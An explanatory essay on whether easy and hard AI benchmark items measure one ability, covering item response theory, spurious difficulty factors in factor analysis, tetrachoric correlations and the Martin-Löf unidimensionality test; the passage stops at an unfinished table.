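# Do Easy and Hard Test Items Measure the Same Capability in AI Systems?

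## What it means for two sets of items to measure one ability

Benchmarks for AI systems are fixed collections of questions or tasks. Psychometricians, who build and check psychological and educational tests, call each question or task an item. They use the term "construct" for the trait or ability that a test's makers want to measure. One benchmark may contain both items that almost every current system gets right and items that most get wrong. Evaluators usually average the results across all items and report a single percentage, which readers then treat as a measure of one ability, such as mathematical reasoning.

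Suppose a language model answers 98% of a benchmark's easy items correctly and 40% of its hard ones. If both sets measure one ability, someone who knew only the easy score could in principle infer a good deal about the hard score, because the easy score places the model on the same scale as the hard items. If the easy items require recall of standard procedures and the hard ones require something else, that person could perhaps infer very little. Two hopes in AI safety depend on such inferences. One is that training a system on easy problems, for which people can supply correct answers, will improve it on hard ones. The other is that good work on tasks that people or programs can reliably grade is evidence about work that nobody can grade.

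### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Analysts call ability latent because they can't observe it directly and must infer it from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that give the probability of a right answer from the respondent's ability and a few properties of the item. Psychologists developed IRT for human examinees, but the mathematics works for any respondent whose answers can be marked right or wrong. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted the three standard IRT models to the answers of about a hundred language models.

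The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), or Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the respondent's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the chance of success is one half. A model with ability 1 has a chance of 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27, of answering an item of difficulty 2 correctly.

The two-parameter model (2PL) adds discrimination, a, which sets how sharply an item separates respondents of higher and lower ability:

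P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The same model's chance of success on an item of the same difficulty falls to 0.12 with a = 2 and rises to 0.38 with a = 0.5. The higher an item's discrimination, the more sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty, so success on an item with low discrimination depends only weakly on ability.

The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor, c, for lucky guesses:

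P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a four-option multiple-choice item with c = 0.25 and a = 2, the chance of a correct answer becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12, or 0.34. Difficulty is then the point of even odds only without guessing, since the formula gives 0.625 at θ = b. The guessing floor matters more for some benchmarks than for others. Dhar and colleagues used each version of the model to pick the most informative half of the items. On school mathematics problems with open answers, the 2PL and 3PL choices were nearly the same, with a median overlap of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice questions the overlap was 0.59, which they attributed to guessing.

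The difficulty b is an estimate based on the answers of a particular group of respondents. It may change when a different group takes the test, even if the item's wording stays the same, so "hard" in this technical sense always means hard for a certain population.

Suppose the Rasch model holds, all the easy items have one difficulty, and all the hard items have another. By these formulas, the scores of 98% on the easy items and 40% on the hard ones put the two difficulties 4.3 units apart. A model that scores 99% on the easy items should then score 57% on the hard ones, and a model that scores 97% should score 31%. A one-point difference on the easy set therefore corresponds to a difference of nine to 17 points on the hard set. If there are only 100 easy items, chance alone moves the easy score by about 1.4 points either way. So even when both sets measure exactly one ability and the difficulties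 are known, a near-perfect easy score predicts the hard score poorly, because it measures that ability imprecisely.

### Local independence and factors

The claim that one ability explains the scores is a specific claim about correlations between items. Sijtsma and van der Ark (2021), in *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research*, split it into two assumptions. Unidimensionality means that a single latent variable underlies all the items. Local independence means that answers to different items are statistically independent among respondents with the same value of that variable.

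In a hypothetical pool of models, half succeed on each of two items 90% of the time, and the other half succeed 30% of the time. Each item's overall success rate is 60%, so if the items were unrelated, models would get both right 36% of the time. Within each half, the rate of getting both right is exactly the product of the separate rates, 0.9 × 0.9 or 0.3 × 0.3, and the average over the pool is 45%. The items therefore correlate, but only because the models differ in ability. If the two items also shared a reading passage, some models would understand it and others would not, so the items would correlate even among models of equal ability.

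The usual check, Yen's Q3, subtracts the fitted model's predicted probability from each scored answer and correlates the residuals for every pair of items. For HellaSwag, a benchmark on choosing the plausible continuation of a text, *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports a mean Q3 of 0.004, with about 1% of item pairs above the customary warning level of 0.20. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the mean is 0.002 and the share is 0.2%. The small share of high pairs is stronger evidence than the low means, because positive correlations within clusters of items and negative ones between clusters cancel out when averaged.

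Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, placed 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on a common map. The farther a model is from an item on this map, the less likely it is to answer correctly, after accounting for the model's general performance and the item's difficulty. The 250 items of one task, Navigation, formed two separate clumps, one with the 145 items whose correct answer is "No" and the other with the 105 whose correct answer is "Yes". A model that tends to answer "Yes" therefore does better on the "Yes" items and worse on the "No" items, whatever its ability at navigation. The two clumps might also differ in content, but across four benchmarks, items grouped more strongly by correct answer when evaluators scored option labels (A, B, C) than when they scored the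 text of the options, which suggests that response habits play a part.

Factor analysis approaches the same matter through the table of correlations. An analyst looks for the smallest number of latent variables, here called factors, that can reproduce the correlations among the items. Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores*, write the one-factor model as

X = ν + λT + ε

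where X is the score on an item, T is the factor, ε is error, ν is the intercept (the expected score of a respondent at the factor's average) and λ is the loading, which gives the change in the score for each unit of the factor. When every variable has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 correlate at 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. Any correlation beyond the product is local dependence, or a sign of a second factor.

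Factor models and IRT are closely related. In the 2PL, a(θ − b) equals aθ − ab, so the discrimination a acts as a loading, and the difficulty b enters through the intercept. The main difference is that a linear factor model uses a straight line, which cannot describe a probability that levels off at 0 and 1. Linear factor analysis of right-or-wrong items can therefore produce a spurious "difficulty factor", which groups items by how hard they are.

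Test items can agree closely without measuring a single factor. Widaman and Revelle point out that coefficient alpha, the most common index of a test's internal consistency, can be fairly high when several dimensions are present. Even when researchers find a single factor, they still have to work out what it represents. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that correlated benchmarks might collectively measure some mixture of model size and amount of training data, which may or may not match what people mean by intelligence.

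### Invariance across groups of respondents

Psychometricians have a well-developed theory of when a test measures "the same thing", which grew out of comparisons between groups of people, such as women and men or residents of different countries. They call the property measurement invariance, or factorial invariance when they test it with factor models. Under William Meredith's formal definition, which Sühr and colleagues adopt, a test is invariant if the distribution of answers at each level of the latent variable is the same in every group. Two people with equal ability should have equal chances on each item, whichever group they belong to. The groups can differ in average ability, because invariance concerns only the link between ability and answers.

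*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes the three standard steps in testing for measurement invariance. Configural invariance requires the same factor structure in each group, with the same items belonging to the same factors. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, so that one more unit of the latent variable has the same effect on an item in every group. If it holds, researchers can compare how the construct relates to other variables across groups. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Without it, an item may be easier for one group than for another at the same ability, and a difference in average scores may come from the items rather than the construct. An individual item that fails in this way shows differential item functioning (DIF).

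Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) observe in *Measurement Invariance* that strict forms of invariance rarely hold, and that researchers often compare scores anyway. In one study in their collection, soldiers reported symptoms of posttraumatic stress before and after deployment to Iraq or Afghanistan. The link between symptoms and answers had changed so much that the researchers recommended treating the two sets of scores as measures of different constructs.

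### From groups of respondents to groups of items

Classical measurement invariance divides models into groups and compares how the same items behave in each group. Comparing easy and hard items instead divides the items and keeps the same models. Paquin and Jain (2026) are among the few to state this difference explicitly. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, they used the answers of 1,000 models to compare the science and non-science items of MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They call their test the "item-side analogue of measurement invariance, not invariance itself". They add that a failed test does not formally show that scores cannot be compared between models.

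In a respondent-side test, the same item appears in both groups, so one can ask whether its loading is equal across them. Easy and hard items have no item in common, so they can't be compared this way. Requiring equal intercepts would also make no sense, because the hard set is hard due to its lower intercepts. But the same models answer both sets, so the comparison must be whether the ability inferred from a model's answers to the easy items agrees, apart from error, with the ability inferred from its answers to the hard items.

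Widaman and Revelle describe classical test theory's standards for items that measure one thing. Parallel measures have equal means, equal true-score variances and equal error variances. Tau-equivalent measures may differ in error variance. Congeneric measures may differ in means, loadings and error variances, as long as a single factor accounts for their correlations. Only the congeneric standard is reasonable for easy and hard items, because they may differ in difficulty, noise and how sharply they separate models, and still measure one ability.

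Items also come in related groups, which reduces how much independent evidence a large benchmark provides. MMLU's questions are grouped by subject, and those within a subject share topics, sources and formats. Paquin and Jain estimate that the effective number of independent observations in their analysis is closer to 57 than to 14,042. If most of the hard items come from two or three subjects, comparing hard items with easy ones partly compares subjects.

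Whether two sets of items measure one ability also depends partly on the models being tested. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a developer who fine-tunes a model on legal questions can raise its overall score without making it generally more capable. Sühr and colleagues conclude that invariance between language models cannot be taken for granted. Similarly, if some developers trained on material resembling a benchmark's easy items and others did not, the link between easy and hard scores will differ from model to model, and an analysis that pools the models may indicate a second ability when they differ only in training.

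### Three questions

"Do easy and hard items measure the same capability?" can mean at least three things:

1. Does one ability explain the scores on both sets?
2. Are the same items hard for all models?
3. Does training on easy items improve performance on hard ones?

Under the 2PL, as Luo and colleagues point out, a model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every item, so all items rank the models in the same order. However, the ranking of items by difficulty can differ between models. Suppose one item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.5, and another has difficulty 1 and discrimination 2. A model of ability 0 has a 50% chance of success on the first item and 12% on the second, while a model of ability 3 has an 82% chance on the first and 98% on the second. The items' curves cross, so the item with the higher difficulty parameter is easier for the more able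 model. The formulas rule this out only if all items have equal discrimination and no guessing floor, as in the Rasch model.

Analysts who follow the Dutch methodologist Robert Mokken test the two properties separately and do not assume a logistic curve. His monotone homogeneity model requires one ability and curves that never fall as ability rises. His double monotonicity model also requires that the curves do not cross. Myszkowski (2020), in *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series*, applied both models to 499 students' answers to the twelve hardest puzzles of Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test. The puzzles broadly met the requirements of the double monotonicity model, and their coefficient for common ordering was 0.475, which counts as medium. Students still solved the harder puzzle of a pair and missed the easier one 2,021 times. This can happen even when items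 have a common order, because the order describes probabilities and individual answers vary around them. In the experience of Sijtsma and van der Ark, a whole set of items rarely has a common order. In their example, 759 patients with leg disorders answered 15 statements about climbing stairs, and the statements about climbing "in a different way" changed places in the order with others among low-scoring patients.

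The third question differs from the others because it concerns what happens to one model after an intervention, while a grid of scores records differences between models at one time. Psychologists similarly distinguish differences among people from changes within a person, and they call variables ergodic when both show the same pattern of correlations. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives height and weight as an example, since taller people are typically heavier and a child who grows taller also gains weight. The two patterns often differ when two kinds of performance draw on one resource. Developers with large computing budgets may produce models that are better at both easy and hard problems, which makes the scores correlate across models. Within one fixed budget, however, more training on easy problems leaves less for hard ones. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ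 from between-person structures* reports such a mismatch in people who worked on a set of cognitive tasks almost daily for about half a year. The correlations among a person's scores over time varied from person to person and did not match the correlations across people.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Each is the percentage of attempts on which a model solves an item, and there is no sampling error.

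| Model | Easy item 1 | Easy item 2 | Hard item 1 | Hard item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 | 50 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 88 | 62 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 95 | 73 | 50 | 27 |
| D | 98 | 82 | 88 | 50 |

The answer to the first question is yes, because the 2PL formula generates every entry from a single ability for each model (−1, 0, 1 and 2 for the four models). The answer to the second is no, because models A, B and C do better on easy item 2 than on hard item 1, while model D does worse. Models A and C also differ in which of the two hard items they do better on.

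Now take three other models on four other items:

| Model | Easy item 3 | Easy item 4 | Hard item 3 | Hard item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 97 | 93 | 30 | 20 |
| Q | 90 | 85 | 60 | 45 |
| R | 80 | 75 | 40 | 30 |

Here the items have the same order of difficulty for every model, so the answer to the second question is yes. The answer to the first is no, because P leads on both easy items and comes last on both hard ones. If success depended on a single ability, and more of it never lowered the chance of success, the best model on one item could not be the worst on another. *Child development with the D-score* gives a list of requirements for invariant measurement, taken from the psychometrician George Engelhard, and the two tables violate different ones. The second table violates the requirement that a more able person must always have the better chance on an item, and the first violates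 the requirement that any person must have a better chance on an easier item than on a harder one.

Neither table is enough to answer the third question. If a developer trains model B on thousands of problems like easy items 1 and 2, its row might become 98, 82, 88 and 50, the same as D's, which would mean the training had raised the one ability behind all four items. Or it might become 99, 97, 12 and 12, because B had learned a shortcut that works only on problems like the easy ones. The original grid is compatible with both results. Transfer can also occur when no single ability is behind all the items. If model R often misreads questions, training on easy items could teach it to read questions properly and raise its row from 80, 75, 40 and 30 to 90, 86, 52 and 41, even though P, Q and R still differ in more than one respect. To find out which result occurs, someone has to train the model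 and test it again.

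## How factor analysis can invent a difficulty factor

Linear factor analysis of right-or-wrong answers can produce a difficulty factor that makes one ability look like two. Psychologists have argued about such factors since 1941.

### The dispute of 1941

In April 1941 the American psychologist J. P. Guilford published a factor analysis of the Seashore Test of Pitch Discrimination, which measures how small a difference in pitch a listener can hear. Its ten subtests ranged from an easy difference of 30 cycles per second to a hard one of 0.5. The task was the same in every subtest, and Guilford had already found that an item's easiness on such tests is proportional to the logarithm of the size of the stimulus (*The psychophysics of mental test difficulty*, 1937), so one factor would have been the natural result. He found three. Loadings on the largest factor fell steadily as the subtests became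 harder, while another factor had its strongest loadings at differences of 2 to 5 cycles per second, and the last at 5 to 12 (Bond, *Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?*, 1994). Guilford could not explain the three factors but accepted them as distinct abilities, and concluded that one kind of item may measure different abilities depending on whether the person finds it easy or hard.

Six months later, *The Factorial Interpretation of Test Difficulty* (Ferguson, 1941) gave a statistical explanation that did not assume extra abilities. It showed that the further apart two items are in difficulty, the lower their maximum possible correlation. Factor analysis of a test with many levels of difficulty therefore tends to produce additional factors, whatever the content of its items.

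### Four items, one ability, two factors

Suppose 100 people answer two easy items and two hard ones. The same 90 people pass both easy items, and the same 10 pass both hard ones. Everyone who passes a hard item also passes the easy ones, so a single ability explains every answer. Psychologists call this pattern a perfect scale.

The ordinary correlation between two right-or-wrong items is known as the phi coefficient:

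φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who pass each item, and p₁₂ is the share who pass both. For the two easy items, φ = (0.9 − 0.81) / 0.09 = 1. For the two hard items, φ = (0.1 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 1. For an easy and a hard item, φ = (0.1 − 0.09) / 0.09 = 0.11. This is the highest φ these pass rates allow, because at most 10% of people can pass both items.

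The analyst next computes the eigenvalues of the correlation table. Each eigenvalue is the variance that one factor accounts for, in units of one item's variance, so the four add up to four. They are 2.22, 1.78, 0 and 0. A common rule is to keep every factor with an eigenvalue of at least 1, which leaves two here. Analysts then usually rotate the factors to make them easier to interpret. After rotation, the easy items have loadings of 1.00 on one factor and 0.06 on the other, and the hard items have the reverse. Anyone who saw only this result would conclude that easy and hard items measure two nearly unrelated abilities.

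Whether the rule keeps a second factor depends on the size of the gap in difficulty. If 60% of people pass the easy items and 40% pass the hard ones, again on a perfect scale, the correlation between an easy and a hard item is 0.67. The eigenvalues are then 3.33 and 0.67, so the rule keeps only one factor.

Ferguson's argument assumed a perfect scale, as McDonald (1967) points out in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*. Real answers are less orderly than that. Two studies from 1958 had seemed to count against Ferguson, but McDonald suggests that their data may have been far from a perfect scale.

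Noise weakens the artefact but does not necessarily remove it. For example, a test might have ten easy items with a pass rate of 90% and ten hard items with a pass rate of 10%. Performance on each item depends on one normally distributed ability plus independent noise, so that the underlying performances on any two items correlate at 0.5. The phi coefficient is then about 0.25 between items of the same difficulty and 0.10 between an easy and a hard one. The two largest eigenvalues are 4.27 and 2.21, and all the others are 0.75, so the second factor still passes the rule easily.

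### How a curve becomes a factor

McDonald attributes difficulty factors to the linear factor model's assumption that the chance of passing an item rises in a straight line with ability. The chance of passing an easy item rises among weak respondents and then levels off near 100%. The chance of passing a hard item stays near zero for most respondents and rises only among the strongest. Very weak and very strong respondents therefore do worse on easy items than a straight line predicts and better on hard ones, while respondents in the middle show the opposite pattern. These errors are correlated across items, so they appear in the analysis as a second factor.

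McDonald's alternative adds a curved term to the model. For an ability x that is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, it becomes

y = b₀ + b₁x + b₂(x² − 1)/√2

where y is the expected score on an item, b₀ is the item's average score, b₁ is the slope and b₂ is the amount of curvature. The curved term is uncorrelated with x, so a linear analysis counts it as a separate factor even though it is calculated from the same ability. If b₂ changes steadily from the easy items to the hard ones, the result is a difficulty factor.

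Researchers can check for this by plotting respondents on the two factors. If the second factor is only a curved function of the first, the points fall along a parabola, apart from measurement error, whereas two separate abilities would normally produce a shapeless cloud. In an analysis of Raven's Progressive Matrices, McDonald found a factor whose loadings were a linear function of the average scores, then showed that it corresponded to the curved term. McDonald's method fits polynomials, which can give probabilities below 0 or above 1, or a chance of success that falls as ability rises. McDonald therefore treats it as a first step, after which the analyst can convert the results to an IRT model whose curves avoid these problems.

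Adding up items into test scores does not avoid the problem. *The Factorial Analysis of Multiple Item Tests* derives the covariance between whole tests of unequal difficulty and finds that a spurious factor still tends to appear. A note added to Bond's article quotes a 2000 study in which Van der Ven and Ellis factored sets of Raven's items that had each passed a check for a single ability. They still found a second factor, which they attributed to skewed score distributions. Researchers who factor the percentage scores of whole AI benchmarks run the same risk when some benchmarks are nearly solved and others are very hard.

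### Tetrachoric correlations

Wherry and Gaylord (1944), in *Factor Pattern of Test Items and Tests as a Function of the Correlation Coefficient*, blamed Ferguson's dilemma on the choice of correlation coefficient and recommended the tetrachoric correlation. This method assumes that a continuous, normally distributed performance lies behind each answer, and that the respondent passes if this performance exceeds a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the underlying performances on two items that would reproduce the observed table of passes and failures.

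*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-step calculation for language models' answers. First, the analyst estimates each item's threshold from the share of respondents who fail it. If 10% fail, the threshold is −1.28, the point on the standard normal curve with 10% of the area to its left. The analyst then finds the correlation that makes the observed counts most likely. If the assumptions hold, differences in difficulty affect the thresholds but not the correlation.

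*smartcor* (2026) reports simulations with 500 respondents and a true correlation of 0.8. The phi coefficient averaged about 0.59, even for items that half the respondents passed, while the tetrachoric estimates centred on 0.8. In the twenty-item example above, every tetrachoric correlation is 0.5, so the largest eigenvalue is 10.5, the other nineteen are 0.5, and the difficulty factor disappears.

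The same distortion affects correlations between respondents. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared language models' yes-or-no confidence judgements on individual items. It used tetrachoric correlations because two models can agree completely on which items are hard and still have a low ordinary correlation if one answers "yes" far more often than the other.

These correlations don't fully solve the problem, however. Analysts calculate each one separately, so no real set of variables may be able to produce the full table. McDonald notes that such a table can have negative eigenvalues, which would mean factors with negative variance. Analysts can replace it with the nearest valid table, as *Joint Estimation* does, but they are then factoring slightly altered correlations. Even with a valid table, they have to decide when a second eigenvalue is too large. *Comparative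 Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of Binary Items* describes the usual practice of looking for a big drop after the first eigenvalue, and says this judgement has no firm quantitative basis.

Bond prefers to fit the Rasch model instead of using factor analysis, since it places items of every difficulty on one scale. This avoids the straight-line assumption that creates the false difficulty factor. But the Rasch model assumes a single ability, so it gives each respondent one number even when the answers depend on two abilities. Evidence for a single ability has to come from how well the model fits, including whether its residuals are correlated, which Yen's Q3 measures. Estimates for individual items can also be unreliable. *Advanced issues in Factor Analysis* (2013), a set of Northwestern University course slides, simulates 500 respondents from a Rasch model in which all nine items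 have the same discrimination, but the estimated discriminations ranged from 0.39 to 0.89.

### Guessing and near-perfect scores

Multiple-choice items distort the correlations further, because some passes are lucky. If everyone in the four-item example who doesn't know an answer guesses among four options, the pass rate on the hard items rises from 10% to 32.5%, and more than two-thirds of those passes are guesses. The correlation between the two hard items falls from 1 to 0.23, although the same ten people still know both answers. The correlation between an easy and a hard item falls from 0.11 to 0.05.

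With guessing, tetrachoric correlations no longer remove the effect of difficulty. They were 1 for every pair of items without guessing, but now fall to about 0.37 for the two hard items and 0.11 for an easy and a hard one, because the method treats each lucky guess as a performance above the threshold. Carroll (1945), in *The effect of difficulty and chance success on correlations between items*, proposed correcting the table of passes and failures for chance before calculating anything. *The Effect of Difficulty and Chance Success on Item-Test Correlation* gives such corrections some support. It compared the same mathematics items in multiple-choice and answer-only form, and most of the multiple-choice statistics did not differ significantly from the values predicted from the answer-only form and a formula for chance success. Language models may not fit such a formula as well, since they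 do not guess at random. Some favour a particular answer, as with the "Yes" and "No" items in BIG-Bench Hard.

Near-perfect scores are a problem even without guessing. If 98 of 100 models pass an easy item and ten pass a hard one, the largest possible phi coefficient is 0.05. The tetrachoric correlation has no such ceiling, but it depends on the two models that failed the easy item. If both also failed the hard item, the estimate is +1 unless the analyst applies a correction for empty cells. If one of them passed the hard item, the estimate is about −0.5. If the two items were unrelated, both models would still fail the hard item 81% of the time, so an estimate of +1 is almost no evidence that the items are related.

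The few failures on a nearly solved benchmark may also come from faulty items. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a low average tetrachoric correlation with the other items as one sign that an item is faulty. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in an answer key, but a very easy item could equally well have a low average because it has too few failures to correlate.

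### When the artefact appears

Simulations by the German psychologist Karl Schweizer and several co-authors suggest that a wide range of difficulty produces extra factors only under certain conditions, though Ferguson's result might imply that it always does. The simulations used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies the factors in advance and tests whether the model fits the data.

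Schweizer and Reiß (2019), in *On the Contextual Conditions Driving a Difficulty Factor*, generated answers that depended on a single ability and varied only the difficulty of the items. A broad range of difficulties was not enough to produce a difficulty factor. A difficulty factor could appear when the test combined very easy and very hard items, all equally extreme, and the model allowed two correlated factors. When a group of items shared the same very high difficulty and the rest varied, almost every combination produced a difficulty factor.

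Groups of extreme items matter because each item then correlates most strongly with others at its own difficulty level. In *Conditions leading to the observation of a difficulty effect*, Schweizer, Di Stefano and Troche (2021) confirmed that items of the same extreme difficulty distort the correlations or covariances used in the analysis. A one-factor model was then likely to fit badly, even though a single ability had generated the answers. An evaluator creates much the same condition by combining a nearly solved benchmark with one that almost every model fails. Items spread evenly from easy to hard are less likely to cause this problem.

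Effects of item position can also look like effects of difficulty. Many tests place their hardest items last, where practice on earlier items or the order itself may affect the answers. Schweizer and Troche (2018) examined a factor that could have come from either difficulty or position. It persisted in virtually all their simulated datasets after they reduced the differences in difficulty, and they identified it as a position effect. This confusion should not arise when a language model answers each item in a separate session.

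### Comparing the result with a one-ability baseline

Researchers can predict the size of a difficulty artefact and check whether it is large enough to explain what they found. A note under Bond's article recommends simulating data from the estimated Rasch measures and factoring them in the same way as the real data. The analyst fits a one-ability model to the real answers and uses it to generate many artificial datasets with the same number of respondents, the same abilities and the same item difficulties. The second eigenvalues of these datasets show how large a second factor to expect from that test if it measures only one ability.

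Parallel analysis, a popular way to choose the number of factors, is less useful because its baseline assumes no underlying ability. It compares the eigenvalues of the real data with those of unrelated random variables. For the nine simulated items in Northwestern University's slides, which had pass rates from about 93% down to 8%, the method gave five factors when the true number was one. A variant based on principal components gave one, and a one-factor model fitted the data well.

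The next table extends the twenty-item example to a case where Guilford's reading is correct. In the rows marked "two abilities", the easy items depend on one ability and the hard items on another. These abilities correlate at 0.5. Pass rates are still 90% for the easy items and 10% for the hard ones, and there is no sampling error.

| What lies behind the answers | Coefficient | Correlation within each set | Correlation between sets | Largest eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue |
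|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | Phi | 0.25 | 0.10 | 4.27 | 2.21 |
| Two abilities | Phi | 0.25 | 0.07 | 3.92 | 2.56 |
| One ability | Tetrachoric | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Two abilities | Tetrachoric | 0.50 | 0.25 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

With phi coefficients, the eigenvalue rule finds two factors in both cases, so the number of factors can't be used to tell them apart. The size of the second eigenvalue can help, since it is 2.21 in one case and 2.56 in the other. If simulated one-ability datasets of the same size have second eigenvalues between 2.0 and 2.4, an observed value of 2.3 is consistent with a single ability, but 2.56 needs some further explanation. With few respondents, the simulated range might run from 1.8 to 2.7, which is too wide to distinguish the two cases. Tetrachoric correlations separate them far better if their assumptions hold.

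Ferguson showed that differences in difficulty can add factors, but not that they produced Guilford's three. Bond finds it hard to believe that there are three separate hearing abilities within such a narrow range of pitch differences. If there were no other evidence, I would start with the same doubt.

McDonald leaves open the possibility that easy and difficult tasks differ in kind as well as in difficulty, and that Guilford's pitch test is an example. A simulation of listeners who differ in only one ability, taking the same ten subtests, could show whether difficulty alone produces three factors of the size Guilford found.

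A difficulty factor's correlation with another test does not easily settle whether the factor reflects a separate ability. In *Inductive Reasoning and its Underlying Structure*, Schweizer, Troche and colleagues (2021) gave 18 of Raven's advanced matrices to 287 students in a scrambled order, so that an item's difficulty was unrelated to its position. Their model had a reasoning factor with equal loadings on all items and a difficulty factor with loadings that followed the share of wrong answers. The difficulty factor correlated at 0.29 with a test of updating information in working memory, slightly more than the reasoning factor did (0.25). The researchers attribute the difficulty factor mainly to a few items of extreme difficulty, and suggest that it picks up variation that the reasoning factor cannot capture. If part of that variation is reasoning ability, the difficulty factor would correlate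 with working memory for the same reason that the reasoning factor does.

A baseline can also mislead if the model that generates it omits features of the real data. Data simulated from a Rasch model contain no guessing and no differences in discrimination, so real multiple-choice answers can depart from them without any second ability. For benchmarks such as MMLU, the simulation needs a guessing floor. The simulated abilities should also follow the real distribution, which may be far from normal because a pool of language models often contains many close relatives of a few base models. Even a second factor that exceeds a well-built baseline could reflect subject matter or answer format if the hard items differ from the easy ones in those respects, so researchers need tests designed to compare an easy half with a hard half.

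## How to test an easy half against a hard half

An analyst who wants to know whether one ability explains the scores on both easy and hard items can proceed as follows:

1. Divide the items into an easy half and a hard half without looking at the answers that will go into the analysis.
2. Check the answer keys, especially in the hard half.
3. Hide some of the answers, fit a one-ability model and a two-ability model to the rest, and see which predicts the hidden answers better.
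4. Estimate the correlation between the two abilities, with an interval that allows for near-copies among the language models.
5. Compare the interval with a threshold chosen in advance.

The "halves" can differ in size. The procedure relies on prediction and estimation because several older significance tests for the same question have weaknesses.

### Choosing the halves

The safest split uses a measure of difficulty from outside the data, such as the levels a benchmark's designers assigned. Both halves should also contain the same subjects in the same proportions.

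Standard software can lead analysts to do otherwise. By default, the test function in eRm, a package for Rasch models, splits the items at their median raw score in the same data, according to R Documentation's *Martin-Löf's Likelihood-Ratio-Test*. This split is circular, and risky when many respondents are related. Suppose 40 of 100 models are fine-tuned copies of one base model, and 60% of the other models solve each of two items. If all the copies fail one item and solve the other, the pass rates become 36% and 76%. The first item goes into the hard half and the second into the easy half, although the unrelated models find them equally hard. With many such items, the hard half contains many that this one family fails. Those items correlate with each other, so membership in the family shows up in the analysis as a "second ability".

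If no outside difficulty ratings exist, the analyst can estimate difficulty on one set of models and run the test on another. *Refinements of Stout's Procedure for Assessing Latent Trait Unidimensionality* (Nandakumar and Stout, 1992) used a similar safeguard in its simulations, with the answers of 500 simulated examinees used to choose items and those of the other 1,500 used to compute the test. All models from the same family should go into the same set, because otherwise the family in the example would influence both the split and the test.

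Wrong answer keys are a particular problem for the hard half because an item with a wrong key looks hard. Paquin and Jain found that MMLU items flagged as faulty in an earlier review had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the other items in that review. In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) rank items for human review by how weakly they relate to the rest of a test. An item that measures a different ability would also rank as suspicious, so deleting every suspicious item could remove the evidence for a second ability. Reviewers should delete an item only if they can see a fault in the item itself.

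### The Martin-Löf test

In the early 1970s, the Swedish statistician Per Martin-Löf proposed a test of two item sets. It relies on a special property of the Rasch model. Among respondents with the same total score, how the total divides between the two halves depends only on the items' difficulties, not on ability.

For example, a test might have two easy items of difficulty −1 and two hard items of difficulty 1. Among respondents with exactly two right answers, the Rasch model predicts that 64% solved both easy items, 35% solved one of each kind, and 1% solved both hard items. If the hard items depended on a separate ability, more than 1% would solve both of them.

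Verhelst (2002), in *Testing the unidimensionality assumption of the Rasch model*, sets out the calculation, which has five steps:

1. Estimate the difficulties of all the items together.
2. Count the respondents with each combination of easy score and hard score.
3. For each total score, use the difficulties to calculate how many respondents should have each combination.
4. Calculate 2 Σ n ln(n / m), where n is the observed number of respondents with a combination, m is the expected number, and the sum runs over all combinations.
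5. Compare the result with a chi-square distribution that has k₁k₂ − 1 degrees of freedom, where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of items in the two halves.

The full statistic also has a term that compares item difficulties estimated within each half with those estimated from the whole test. In Verhelst's simulations, this term never contributed more than 2.5% of the total.

Suppose 1,000 respondents in the example have a total score of two. The model predicts that 641 solved both easy items, 347 solved one easy and one hard item, and 12 solved both hard items, but the actual numbers are 600, 360 and 40. With the difficulties held at these values, this group alone adds about 45 to the statistic, compared with a 5% threshold of 7.8 for the whole test, which has three degrees of freedom.

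Unequal discrimination and guessing can cause a rejection, but a gap in difficulty alone does not, because the third step allows for it. On a multiple-choice benchmark, lucky answers from weak models leave too many respondents with a low easy score and a relatively high hard score. A second ability would have much the same effect.

The chi-square distribution is also a poor guide for tests of realistic length. In *A note on the Martin-Löf test for unidimensionality*, Verguts and De Boeck simulated one-ability data for 24 items split into halves of 12. The test should have rejected a single ability in 5% of the datasets, but it did so in none of 500, even with 5,000 respondents in each, because too many combinations of scores on the two halves had hardly any respondents. They follow a rule of thumb that every combination should have an expected count of at least five. Two halves of 100 items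 have 101 × 101 combinations, so the rule requires at least 51,005 respondents. Analysts of language models therefore need to find the rejection threshold by simulating data from a fitted one-ability model.

Verhelst also measured how often the test detects a second ability. In one set of simulations, 1,000 respondents answered 8 items that depended on one ability and 11 that depended on another, all of the same difficulty. The table shows the percentage of datasets in which each method rejected the hypothesis of a single ability.

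| True correlation between the abilities | Martin-Löf test | Verhelst's alternative | Splitting respondents by one item |
|---|---|---|---|
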